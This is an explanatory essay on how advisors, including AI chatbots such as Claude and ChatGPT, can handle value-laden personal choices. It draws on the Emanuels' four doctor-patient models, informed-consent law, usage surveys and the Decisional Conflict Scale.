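# Paternalistic, Informative and Deliberative Roles for AI Advisors on Value-Laden Choices

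## What is a value-laden choice, and what can an advisor do about it?

A value-laden choice is one whose best option depends on how the person choosing weighs the outcomes, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Doctors call such choices preference-sensitive. For example, two patients with the same cancer and the same odds can sensibly pick different treatments because one cares most about living longer and the other about staying well in the time they have left. Many decisions outside medicine are also value-laden, including whether to have children and when to retire. People have long asked doctors, friends and clergy for advice on these choices, and many now also ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

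Take an everyday case. Ruth has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, and her partner does not want to move there.

Part of her problem is factual. She needs to know how much more she would take home after tax and the higher rent, whether the employer is likely to last, and whether her partner could find work there. She can look some of this up, and a well-informed advisor can do it faster. Other questions, such as whether she would like the work, call for forecasts that nobody can be sure of. Even if she had every answer, she would still have to decide whether the extra money each month is worth taking her partner away from friends he has had since school. Someone else with the same offer and the same facts could decide the other way, and neither of them would necessarily be mistaken.

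One rough test for telling the factual part of a choice from the value part is to ask what would settle a disagreement about it. Ruth and her sister can settle a disagreement about rents by checking a few listings. If they disagree about whether the money is worth a year of weekends on trains, one may persuade the other, but they can't look up the answer. The two parts are sometimes hard to separate. How much Ruth would miss her partner on weeknights is a fact about her future feelings, which she may predict badly, but how much that should count in her decision is a matter of value. "I could never live there" might be a prediction about how she would feel or a judgment about what matters to her, and an advisor who mistakes one for the other will give the wrong kind of help.

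The distinction matters because it changes what an advisor can claim to know. An advisor may know far more than Ruth about salaries and housing, but it is much less clear how anyone else could be the expert on how much weight she should give her partner's happiness. Some philosophers and doctors think an advisor can teach her something even there, and much of the dispute about good advice is about whether they are right.

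### Recommending, listing, helping to think

The most direct thing an advisor can do is recommend that Ruth take the job or turn it down, and leave her free to ignore the recommendation. Often that is what she came for. A friend who has watched several couples go through the same thing may be withholding their most useful knowledge if they don't tell her how it went. But no recommendation follows from the facts alone. To get from the salary figures to "take it", the advisor has to judge how much the money and the partner each matter, and unless Ruth has supplied those weights, they are the advisor's. The advisor has usually heard only Ruth's side, too. Anthropic (2026), in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, warns against its own AI model, Claude, giving confident verdicts on a one-sided account, such as agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right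 call".

An advisor can instead just set out the options and the evidence on each. Ruth could accept, decline, ask to work remotely, commute for a trial year, or use the offer to get a raise where she is. This approach is attractive because it leaves the weighing to her. But she may already know all this and still be stuck because the weighing is what she finds hard. The advisor also has to choose what to list, in what order and in which words. "A 30% raise" and "three hours from your partner's mother" could both be accurate, but they would push her in opposite directions.

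The advisor can instead ask questions and give no verdict. It might ask Ruth what the extra money would be for, whether she would want this job if it paid what she earns now, and whether she would be relieved or alarmed if her partner agreed tomorrow. This is usually called guided reflection. Writers on AI often call it "deliberative", which is confusing because a deliberative advisor in medical ethics argues for particular values and makes recommendations. Newsday described Scott Criqui, a human resources executive near Kansas City, who gave an AI a statement of his values and his personality assessment results. He uses it to check big career decisions and to suggest questions he should be asking himself. He also wonders whether he relies on it too much, and has had to remind himself that he can talk to other people.

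Guided reflection helps with the part of the decision that only Ruth can supply, but some people find it a maddening reply to a plain question. Questions can also steer a person as strongly as advice does, for example if five are about the partner and none are about the career. And they will not necessarily help someone who has a fact wrong, such as the rent.

In practice, advisors combine these approaches, and a good friend might use all of them in one evening. Medical ethicists distinguish four roles: paternalistic, informative, interpretive and deliberative. The roles differ mainly in how the advisor handles the patient's values.

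### Paternalism, soft and hard

People who object to recommendations often call them paternalistic, which is a more specific charge than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) defines paternalism as interference by a state or an individual with another person, against that person's will, on the ground that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm. Suppose Ruth accepts the job, and her brother, sure that she will be miserable, calls the employer and withdraws her acceptance. He has acted paternalistically because he interfered against her will and for her sake. If he did it to keep a babysitter nearby, he still wronged her, but he didn't act paternalistically.

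*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, an article on patients' capacity to decide, describes a less obvious case of paternalism. An advisor can go along with what a person wants and still be paternalistic, if the deciding reason is that thwarting her would itself harm her. If Ruth's brother helps her pack only because refusing would upset her, he has not recognized that the decision is hers.

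Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides one that is both informed and voluntary. In the stock example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and there is no way to warn him. Holding him back is soft paternalism, since he presumably wants to reach the other side and doesn't want to fall. If he knows the bridge is damaged and steps onto it anyway, holding him back is hard paternalism.

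"Soft paternalism" is also the name of a view about when interference is acceptable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's strict version, the state may interfere only when it must do so to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives a slightly looser version, in which only choices that are not substantially voluntary are open to paternalistic restriction. The philosopher Joel Feinberg said that soft paternalism is not paternalism at all, because the rescuer at the bridge doesn't override anything the man has decided.

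Medical writers often distinguish hard from soft paternalism by competence instead, calling it hard when the patient is competent and soft when she is not. The two tests can give different results. Suppose Ruth, who is competent, has mistaken the gross salary for take-home pay. Stopping her from signing until she has read the letter again is soft paternalism by the test of knowledge but hard paternalism by the test of competence. The test of knowledge is more useful for ordinary advice, since most people who ask for advice are competent and many of them have some fact wrong.

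The argument for paternalism is that if one can stop people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Arneson gives two liberal replies. The practical reply is that a policy of allowing paternalism does more harm than good over time, or less good than a flat refusal would. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever the consequences.

Value-laden choices add a difficulty, because people disagree about what counts as "better off". Ruth's brother thinks she would be better off at home, and Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two things he could mean. He might say that Ruth is mistaken by her own standards, because she has always put the people she loves ahead of money and the offer has dazzled her. This is internal paternalism, which measures her present judgment against a standard within her own point of view, including that of her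 "true" or "ideal" self. Or he might hold that family matters more than a career whether or not anything in Ruth's outlook supports it, which is external paternalism. The internal version sounds gentler, but it also lets the brother overrule Ruth while claiming to speak for her, and he may be wrong about what she cares about.

The plain recommendation, "I think you should take it," removes none of Ruth's options and blocks none of her decisions. It gives her the advisor's opinion, and ideally the reasons for it, all of which she can reject. By the encyclopedia's definition, the recommendation is not paternalistic in itself because it doesn't interfere with her against her will, even if it reflects the advisor's values and even if it is bad advice.

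Philosophers disagree about whether the related practice of persuasion is paternalistic. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article on doctors and patients, describes three positions. The common view is that rational persuasion is not paternalistic, because it appeals to the other person's ability to reason. Tsai argues that it can be, when the persuader acts from concern mixed with distrust, conveys that the other person cannot reason well enough, and interferes with her reasoning for herself. The article itself argues that persuading is generally paternalistic but that convincing, which means offering arguments without manipulation, is not. The disagreement is partly about words, since what most writers call rational persuasion is close to what the article calls convincing. All three positions allow an advisor to give honest reasons and then let the matter drop.

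Advice can become paternalistic because of what comes with it. *How to reveal disguised paternalism* describes a physician who informs a patient in a way that leaves the patient unable to decline treatment. The physician can then justify this by finding the patient incompetent, which makes hard paternalism look like soft paternalism. An advisor who wanted Ruth to go could do much the same without recommending anything, by quoting the salary and leaving out the rent, even while claiming only to list the facts.

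### Three senses of autonomy

The right that Arneson mentions depends on what autonomy is, and later arguments about advice use the word in three senses that are easy to confuse.

The simplest sense of autonomy is control over the choice. Ruth is autonomous in this sense if she makes the decision herself and nobody forces or tricks her. She would be just as autonomous if she decided by tossing a coin, because this sense doesn't depend on how well she decides.

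Autonomy can also mean self-understanding. In this sense, Ruth chooses autonomously when she knows what she cares about and her choice fits it. But people can be wrong about what they care about. Ruth might believe she wants the money when she actually wants recognition for her work, which her current boss could give her without the move. Control over the decision doesn't protect her from that kind of mistake, but an advisor who asks the right question might.

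The most demanding sense of autonomy requires critical reflection on one's own values. Ruth may know that status matters a great deal to her without having asked whether it should, or whether she just took the idea over from her parents. On this view, she is fully autonomous only once she has examined her values and either stands by them or changes them. An advisor might help by arguing with her, which an advisor concerned only with control would be very reluctant to do.

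So "respect her autonomy" is too vague to act on by itself. It can mean giving Ruth the facts and keeping quiet, drawing her out, or challenging her, and two advisors who sincerely endorse it could treat her quite differently.

### Conflict before, regret after

Researchers who study decisions also use the concepts of decisional conflict and decision regret. Decisional conflict is uncertainty about which option to take, as when Ruth lies awake and decides at midnight to accept the job, then by three decides to decline it. Decision regret is remorse about a choice already made, as when she has moved to the new flat and a year later wishes she had stayed. Researchers can measure both with questionnaires, usually scored from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more conflict or regret.

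Conflict and regret are imperfect measures of how good advice is. Ruth could escape conflict by letting her brother decide, or by never thinking about her partner. Regret depends partly on luck, because a careful decision can turn out badly if the employer goes out of business.

### How many people ask an AI

The closest count of value-laden choices comes from Anthropic. Its researchers randomly sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives, excluding requests for objective information or general opinions. That left roughly 38,000 conversations, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about work and careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Anthropic's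 examples include whether to take a job and whether to move halfway across the world, which are similar to Ruth's choice.

The figures for ChatGPT are larger but less specific. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask it health-related questions. In January, the company's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or more than 200 million people. The two counts may not cover quite the same questions, so the rise between them is uncertain. Many of these questions are also purely factual, such as what a lab result means. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's usage data, that "practical guidance" made up 28.1% of consumer requests in September 2026, more than any other category.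 That category is also too broad to measure personal advice, because it includes tutoring and how-to questions.

Surveys give fairly similar figures for how many American adults use AI chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 people in June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. In the same survey, 22% said they look for information about treatments and 15% said they use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts use in the past year at 32%. A survey by West Health and Gallup from the last three months of 2025 found one in four (West Health, 2026).

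Advice on the rest of life is harder to count, partly because surveys group it with other uses. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) lists advice on relationships, friendships or life choices alongside roleplay and romantic chat as companion-style uses. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys and usage analyses suggesting that up to 20% of people who use large language models regularly ask them for personal advice. This may be much more common among heavy users. Of the 121 participants in an experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But 43% of the participants used chatbots several times a day, so they don't represent the general public well.

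Anthropic found that some of these people told Claude they had come to it because they could not afford or reach a professional. Only 22% mentioned looking for support elsewhere, whether from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, though others may have done so without saying. Because the transcripts end with the conversation, Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

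## What roles has medical ethics given the advisor?

In 1956 the psychiatrists Thomas Szasz and Marc Hollender described three kinds of relationship between doctor and patient, according to how much each does. *The Doctor-Patient Relationship and Its Historical Context* (Szasz, Knoff and Hollender, 1958) compares each kind to a stage of family life. When a patient is in a coma, the doctor acts and the patient cannot respond, as with a parent and an infant. With an acute infection, the doctor says what to do and the patient obeys, more or less like an adolescent. With most chronic illnesses the two are adult partners, because the doctor needs the patient's help to manage the disease. The scheme leaves open whose values should decide between two reasonable treatments.

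In *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age* (1972), the medical ethicist Robert Veatch criticized the "engineering" doctor, who presents the facts and lets the patient choose. He thought a doctor could not present only facts, because deciding which facts are significant requires a value judgment. He also thought the role was wrong, because it makes the doctor like a plumber who asks no moral questions about the job.

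At the other extreme, the "priestly" doctor makes the value judgment for the patient. In Veatch's hypothetical example, a pregnant woman has taken thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, and her doctor tells her that, "speaking-as-a-physician", she shouldn't take the risk. Doctors learn the odds through medical training, but Veatch asked what in that training qualifies anyone to say which odds are acceptable. He used the term "generalization of expertise" for the mistake of treating medical expertise as expertise in values.

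Robert Veatch liked the idea of doctor and patient as colleagues but thought that differences of class, money and values usually made it unrealistic. He preferred a "contractual" relationship, in which the patient's values set the framework and the doctor makes the many small decisions within it. A doctor who cannot in good conscience work on those terms can decline the contract or end it.

### What the law began to require

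In the same year, a federal appeals court decision, *Canterbury v. Spence* (D.C. Cir. 1972), changed what American doctors had to tell their patients. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist, had back surgery in 1959. By his account, the surgeon, William Spence, mentioned no risks. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after the operation and within hours could not move his legs. At the trial nine years later, he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and that telling patients so was bad practice because it might scare them away from surgery they needed.

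Most courts at the time decided whether a doctor should have disclosed a risk by looking at what doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any real custom existed, and objected that such a rule would let doctors decide how much patients could know about their own decision. Under its new test, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant. The court did not require doctors to mention every risk or to guess what each patient would find important. It made exceptions for emergencies and for patients whom disclosure itself would seriously harm, but a doctor could not withhold a risk just because the patient might then refuse treatment. According to Canterbury's obituary in Valley News, Spence eventually won the case, although the ruling became a foundation of informed consent.

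The ruling is about facts, so a doctor can comply with it fully and still be little help to a patient who understands both treatments but can't choose between them.

### Four models

Twenty years later, the American physicians Emanuel and Emanuel thought the debate had become stuck between the doctor's authority and the patient's control. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* describes four roles, deliberately simplified as ideals and not legal minimums.

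| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's duty | The patient's autonomy | The doctor's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Promote her well-being, whatever she now prefers | Agreeing with the doctor, now or later | Guardian |
| Informative | Clear, fixed and known to her | Give her the relevant facts and carry out her choice | Control over her care | Technical expert |
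| Interpretive | Half-formed and conflicting | Also help her work out what she values | Understanding herself | Counselor |
| Deliberative | Open to change through moral discussion | Also persuade her of the most admirable values | Moral self-development | Friend or teacher |

The paternalistic doctor works out which treatment is most likely to restore the patient's health, then presents selected information that will encourage her to agree to it. This takes little knowledge of her as a person, since the doctor assumes that doctor and patient want the same things and that she will eventually be grateful. The informative doctor assumes that the patient lacks only facts. Neither the doctor's own values nor the doctor's opinion of the patient's values plays any part in the choice.

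The interpretive doctor gives the same facts but expects the patient to be unsure what she wants. Together they reconstruct her goals and commitments and look for the treatment that fits them. This can take some care, because one value may support different recommendations. *Whose voice is heard?*, an article on planning ahead for psychiatric care, gives the example of a woman who cares a great deal about her work. Her clinician might avoid drugs that would stop her getting up in the morning. But if she most minds colleagues seeing her symptoms, the clinician might suggest time off instead.

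The deliberative doctor also tells the patient what she should do and which values deserve more weight. The doctor may persuade but not coerce, and may discuss only health-related values, meaning those that affect her illness and treatment or that the illness affects. This can still include a wide range of values, since a serious cancer affects nearly everything in a person's life.

Hui (2005), in *The centrality of patient-physician relationship to medical professionalism*, regards these roles as little more than a more sophisticated version of Veatch's. That is fair for the paternalistic and informative doctors, who closely resemble Veatch's priest and engineer, but Hui names no counterpart in Veatch for the deliberative doctor.

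Of the three senses of autonomy already described, the informative model rests on control, the interpretive model on self-understanding and the deliberative model on critical reflection. Under the paternalistic model, the doctor asks only for the patient's assent, a very limited kind of autonomy.

Emanuel and Emanuel also mention, but reject outright, an "instrumental" model, in which the doctor uses the patient for some other goal, as in the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* treats this model as a warning about medical AI that hospitals adopt to save money rather than to help patients.

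### One patient, four replies

The Emanuels apply the roles to the case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. Her tumor is 3.5 cm across, and doctors have found no sign that it has spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself. She must choose between a mastectomy, which removes the breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and usually comes with radiation. She must also decide whether to add chemotherapy in case some cancer has spread undetected. The medical evidence in the replies dates from 1992.

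The paternalistic doctor tells a woman with breast cancer that lumpectomy with radiation is the better option and has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. The doctor also says she should have chemotherapy, because she is young and a few months of hardship are "worth" the possible extra years. The doctor mentions the studies that favor chemotherapy but not those that found no benefit.

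The informative doctor tells her that about 80% of women survive ten years with either mastectomy or lumpectomy plus radiation. After lumpectomy without radiation, the cancer returns in the breast in 30% to 40% of cases. Individual studies suggest that chemotherapy doesn't improve overall survival for women like her, but a review of all the studies suggests that it does. The doctor also tells her that she could join a clinical trial, offers more information if she wants it, and doesn't tell her what to do.

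The interpretive doctor first talks with the patient about her life, then tells her that her wishes seem to conflict. She wants to fight the cancer, but also to keep a healthy self-image and have time outside the hospital. To reconcile these wishes, the doctor suggests radiation but not chemotherapy, which would mean months of treatment for a small and disputed benefit while she is rebuilding her life. The doctor asks, "Do I understand you?" and offers to talk again in a few days.

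The deliberative doctor also asks the patient about her values, then recommends radiation and a trial of chemotherapy. The doctor's reasons for the trial are that patients in trials get excellent care and that she would be helping women who face the same choice later, as earlier volunteers helped her. The doctor mentions not being involved in the study.

The three doctors who take a view all favor lumpectomy with radiation, but they disagree about chemotherapy. The paternalistic doctor is for it, the interpretive doctor is against it, and the deliberative doctor wants the patient to join a trial. The interpretive and deliberative doctors both take a side, but they differ in where the values behind their advice come from. The interpretive doctor advises against chemotherapy because of what the patient has said about her life. The deliberative doctor appeals to a duty to future patients, which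 the patient may never have mentioned, and the trial could put her through the months of chemotherapy that the interpretive doctor thought she didn't want.

Emanuel and Emanuel admit that the speeches may seem like caricatures, since the patient never replies. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to write a dialogue for each role using the same case. Its paternalistic doctor pressed for a mastectomy, the opposite of what the Emanuels' paternalistic doctor wanted. This suggests that a patient's treatment can depend heavily on who is being paternalistic.

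### What is wrong with each of them

Emanuel and Emanuel reject paternalism outside emergencies because doctors can no longer assume that patients share their values. They add that doctors rarely defend it as an ideal for routine care. That may understate doctors' support for it. *What Predicts Patients' Willingness to Undergo Online Treatment* describes Falkum and Førde's survey of 990 Norwegian physicians, in which almost half said that the doctor, as the expert, should decide what is best in most circumstances. More than 80% called the patient a "customer" who should hear about the alternatives, so many must have agreed with both views.

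Their first objection is that the informative doctor is cold. Patients expect a doctor to care about what the illness means to them and to use experience to make a recommendation, but the informative doctor avoids recommending for fear of taking over the decision. Another of their objections is that the role encourages specialization and makes medicine more impersonal. Their main complaint is that the informative doctor assumes people already know what they want. People are often unsure, and they can also have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. For example, a smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes. The informative doctor doesn't help her decide which desire to act on.

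The interpretive doctor does help with that, but may do it badly. Doctors with little time and no training in this kind of conversation can attribute their own values to the patient without noticing, and a frightened patient may well say yes to "Do I understand you?" The Emanuels also object that this doctor can't criticize a patient's values, which good doctors routinely do when they urge smokers with high cholesterol to quit and patients with HIV to practice safer sex. The smoking example is weaker than it looks, because many smokers already want to quit and the doctor can appeal to that. Safer sex is a better example, because the doctor is asking the patient to take responsibility for other people, whether or not the patient already cares about them.

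Against the deliberative doctor, Emanuel and Emanuel list four objections:

- Doctors have no privileged knowledge of how health ranks against other values, and they disagree with one another and with their patients about it.
- A patient's treatment would depend on the values of the doctor who happened to see her.
- People go to a doctor for health care and not to revise their values.
- Persuasion can easily turn into paternalism.

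Hui shares some of these worries and prefers the interpretive doctor, because the deliberative doctor still judges the patient's values and has enormous influence over what the patient decides.

### The case for persuasion

The Emanuels nevertheless choose the deliberative doctor as the standard, and would require a justification for using another role. They give six reasons:

1. Autonomy takes more than control over a decision. People must also assess their values critically and affirm them.
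2. The ideal doctor in books, art and popular culture is a caring one who makes a recommendation and tries to persuade the patient to accept it.
3. Persuading is different from imposing. In Plato's *Laws*, the doctor who treats slaves gives orders, while the doctor who treats free people discusses the illness and starts treatment only after persuading them.
4. Patients already choose doctors partly for their values, such as an obstetrician who does few prenatal tests or a cardiologist who favors aggressive procedures.
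5. Society expects doctors to promote some values, for example by telling people to drink less.
6. Many doctors are bad at discussing values, but this is partly because the informative model has discouraged it. Medical schools could teach the skill, and insurers could pay for the time.

The appeals to the ideal doctor and to what society expects show that people are used to persuasion, but they don't prove that it is right. The point about choosing a doctor also counts against the deliberative role, because a woman who looks for an obstetrician who shares her views isn't asking someone to change them. The point about training answers a practical worry but gives no reason to want deliberative doctors.

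The distinction between persuading and imposing is sound but hard to maintain in practice. *Paternalistic persuasion* describes a video recording from a Norwegian hospital of a man facing a kidney stone operation, who dreaded the spinal needle and wanted to be unconscious. The doctor listened but kept arguing for a spinal block. The patient asked again about a general anesthetic, was told that it was frightening too, and hesitantly gave in. Nobody forced him, but he doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Second-order desires can make it easier to move from persuading to imposing, because a doctor can decide that the patient's stated wish is superficial and that deep down he wants the safer option. The Council of Europe goes further and suggests that the deliberative model conflicts with the European rule that patients must consent free of pressure from anyone, but that would be true only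 if every honest argument counted as pressure.

The first reason, about autonomy, is the most important. Emanuel and Emanuel hold that people examine their values by talking with others who know them well and can describe who they ought to be. The deliberative doctor talks with patients in this way, and so supports their autonomy better than doctors in the other roles do.

One could deny that autonomy requires critical reflection. A woman who refuses a blood transfusion because of a faith she has never questioned still seems to be making her own decision, and the law lets her make it. The Emanuels can answer that critical reflection is an ideal to aim for, and that the doctor should respect her refusal even if she falls short of it. This is a good answer as long as nobody makes respect for a patient's choice depend on meeting the ideal.

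Persuading a patient is harder to justify than helping her reflect. Even if the woman with breast cancer should examine her values, someone could help her do so by asking difficult questions or describing how other patients have thought about trials, without telling her that altruism ought to weigh more. The doctor's own ranking of values is worth hearing only if the doctor has some insight into values, and Veatch's thalidomide example illustrates that medical school doesn't provide it.

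A good case for helping future patients is good whoever makes it, and a defender could add that friends' arguments help even though friends have no special insight either. But patients also respond to the person making the argument. Another patient in *Paternalistic persuasion*, who had bowel cancer, was choosing between two equally effective drugs. She first wanted the one that risked diarrhea because she feared the numbness the other could cause. She switched after the doctor explained how to limit the numbness, and said, "You are the one, of course, with the competence and experience". Deferring was reasonable because much of the dispute was about side effects. It would have made much less sense if the doctor had been telling her how much to care about strangers, and the doctor might not be able to tell which kind of agreement she had given.

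Few doctors know a patient well enough to say who that patient ought to be. A friend of twenty years may be able to, but a cancer specialist on the second visit probably can't.

The argument from autonomy gives doctors a good reason to help patients examine their values, but it doesn't make the doctor's own values a better guide than the patient's. It still allows a doctor to argue openly for a value, as long as the doctor calls it a personal view and accepts the patient's refusal. Doctors also know facts relevant to a patient's values, such as how earlier patients felt about their treatment a year later. A patient may find these facts more useful than an argument about what is admirable.

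### Shared decision-making

By 1992 many people who disliked both paternalism and merely informing patients were calling for "shared decision-making". Emanuel and Emanuel thought some of them were advocating the informative model under a new name. If the doctor supplies only facts and the patient supplies all the values, the two are dividing the decision more than sharing it. Emanuel and Emanuel quote Dan Brock and Steven Wartman, who say the doctor brings medical knowledge and the patient brings aims and values, and David Eddy, who wrote that what matters is "what Mrs. Smith thinks".

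Under the best-known later account, the doctor has to do more. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) list four features of a shared decision: at least the doctor and the patient take part, both share information, both take steps to build a consensus, and they agree on a treatment. In *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999) compare shared decisions with paternalistic and "informed" ones at three stages: exchanging information, deliberating and deciding. In an informed decision, the doctor gives information to the patient, who then deliberates and decides alone. In a shared decision, both give information, and each says which treatment they prefer and why.

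The Emanuels' charge doesn't apply to this version. Charles and colleagues also quote Eddy, as an advocate of the informed model rather than the shared one. But the doctor in their shared model doesn't have to be deliberative in the Emanuels' sense. The doctor states a preference about treatments and gives reasons, which could rest entirely on the patient's values. Because the model requires agreement, a patient who still disagrees at the end either has to give way or hasn't had a shared decision.

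In practice, advisors mix these roles. Charles, Gafni and Whelan's *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999) allows for approaches between these roles and for changes of approach during a single visit. For example, a patient might start out wanting to decide jointly, then learn enough to decide alone.

The term "shared decision making" is still used inconsistently. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses it as another name for the informative model, while *Ethical Models of Physician–Patient Relationship Revisited* presents the deliberative model as a way to promote it. A doctor who promises to share a decision might therefore plan either to give no opinion or to argue for one.

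### Later revisions

In *New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction*, Agarwal and Murinson (2012) object that the four models run along a single scale, from patients with unformed values and little autonomy at the paternalistic end to patients with well-formed values and high autonomy at the informative end. They treat values and autonomy as separate dimensions and add a third, the patient's medical knowledge, because so many patients now read about their condition online before seeing a doctor.

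Their examples are persuasive. A business executive with a rare disease may insist on making every decision but not know what he values about his health. A doctor who mistakes his confidence for clarity will give him the facts and leave him to choose badly. He needs help working out his values before he makes the decision himself. Another patient may know what matters to her but come from a culture in which families decide together. If the doctor reaches an agreement with her alone, it may not hold once she discusses it with her family, and the doctor may wrongly think her unreliable. Inviting her relatives to the appointment would work better.

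This criticism is not quite fair to the Emanuels. They say that each model involves a different conception of autonomy, rather than ranking the models by amount of autonomy. Their paternalistic doctor also assumes that values are objective and shared, not that the patient's are unformed. But the practical point holds, since a patient can want to be in charge without knowing what they want, or the reverse.

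Others doubt that doctors should have a standard model at all. For *Physician-Patient Relations*, Clarke, Hall and Rosencrance (2004) interviewed 51 people with heart failure at a large teaching hospital. About three-quarters wanted as much information as possible, and a similar share usually discussed decisions with family or friends. The patients wanted a say in whether they would go on a ventilator, have care at home or take expensive drugs, but many were happy to leave more technical decisions to the doctor. The paper concludes that doctors should ask each patient how she wants to decide. The study was small and limited to one hospital, but the suggestion is sensible, and asking takes little effort. It won't help much with a patient who doesn't know how she wants to decide. And if she says "just tell me what to do", the doctor still has to find out what she cares about or guess.

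### Two meanings of "deliberative"

The Emanuels thought their models could also apply to lawyers, teachers and clergy. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) adapts them to search engines, which could act as customer servants, librarians, journalists or teachers. As the models have spread, some writers have come to use "deliberative" in a weaker sense, for almost any thoughtful discussion of values. *The Deception of Certainty*, an article on machine learning and doctors' authority, describes a "deliberative process" in which the moral evaluation is ultimately up to the patient.

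GPT-4's deliberative doctor was closer to the weaker meaning, even though the prompt included the stronger one. For this dialogue, Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Emanuels' own description of the role, which includes suggesting why some values are worthier. In the published excerpts, the doctor asks the patient which values "resonate" with her, proposes a lumpectomy with radiation and hormone therapy to suit them, and checks that the plan matches her priorities. The doctor doesn't argue that she should care about anything else, and so acts as an interpretive doctor. This evidence is limited to excerpts, and GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well.

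An AI that only asks questions is closer to the interpretive role than to the deliberative one, but it does less than an interpretive doctor, who also explains the facts and says which option seems to fit the patient's values. If an AI asks Ruth what the extra money would be for and stops there, it has done only part of the interpretive job. To be deliberative in the Emanuels' sense, it would have to tell her something like "your partner's friendships should count for more than you're allowing, and I think you should turn the job down".

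## How can anyone tell whether a decision was made well?

Luck can make a careful decision turn out badly, as when Ruth's new employer goes out of business, or a careless one turn out well. Yet most people judge a decision by its outcome. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a company that judges a hire by how well the new employee performs, whether or not anyone thought carefully about the choice.

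People judging a decision find it hard to ignore the outcome, even when they try. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to people, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but still rated the same decision higher when it had gone well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the same bias.

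People may be more forgiving of their own decisions. *Decision regret after partial nephrectomy for benign small renal masses* covers 58 patients whose surgeons removed part of a kidney because of a growth that proved harmless. Even knowing this, 88% thought surgery had been right. Perhaps they accepted that nobody could have been sure beforehand, or didn't want to believe the operation had been for nothing. But 29% would have preferred a biopsy first, which is a complaint about how the decision was made.

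An outsider also cannot judge a value-laden decision from the chosen option alone. Suppose treatment A gives a man a 90% chance that his cancer never returns and a 40% chance of a lasting side effect, while treatment B gives him 80% and 10%. Decision theorists multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If he values a cure at 100 points and rates the side effect at minus 20, A scores 90 − 8 = 82 and B scores 80 − 2 = 78, so A is better for him. If he rates the side effect at minus 50, A scores 90 − 20 = 70 and B scores 80 − 5 = 75, so B is better.

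Few people decide this way, as Hamilton, Lillie and colleagues (2017) note in *What is a good medical decision?*, and people often form their preferences while deciding. So researchers usually look for indirect signs of a good decision, such as whether the person felt ready to choose, knew the facts, chose an option that fit their values and was glad of it later.

### The Decisional Conflict Scale

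The most common measure of decisional conflict is a questionnaire by Annette O'Connor. *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995) reports a test on 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. The scoring rules are in O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993, updated 2010).

The respondent first ticks the option she prefers, or "unsure". This answer doesn't affect the score. She then rates 16 statements from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". All the statements are positive, so disagreeing means more conflict. The total score is the average rating multiplied by 25, so it ranges from 0 to 100. Each of the five subscales is scored the same way.

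Suppose Ruth fills it out a week before she has to answer the employer, and she takes "risks and side effects" to mean drawbacks. She is leaning toward accepting.

| Subscale | What the statements cover | Ruth's ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (items 1–3) | Knowing the options, their benefits and their risks | 1, 1, 1 | 3 ÷ 3 × 25 = 25 |
| Values clarity (4–6) | Knowing which benefits and risks matter most, and which of the two matters more | 2, 2, 3 | 7 ÷ 3 × 25 = 58.3 |
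| Support (7–9) | Having support, no pressure and enough advice | 1, 2, 1 | 4 ÷ 3 × 25 = 33.3 |
| Uncertainty (10–12) | Being clear about the best choice, feeling sure, finding it easy | 3, 3, 4 | 10 ÷ 3 × 25 = 83.3 |
| Effective decision (13–16) | Choosing with information and by one's values, expecting to stick with it, being satisfied | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 8 ÷ 4 × 25 = 50 |
| Total | | Sum of 32 | 32 ÷ 16 × 25 = 50 |

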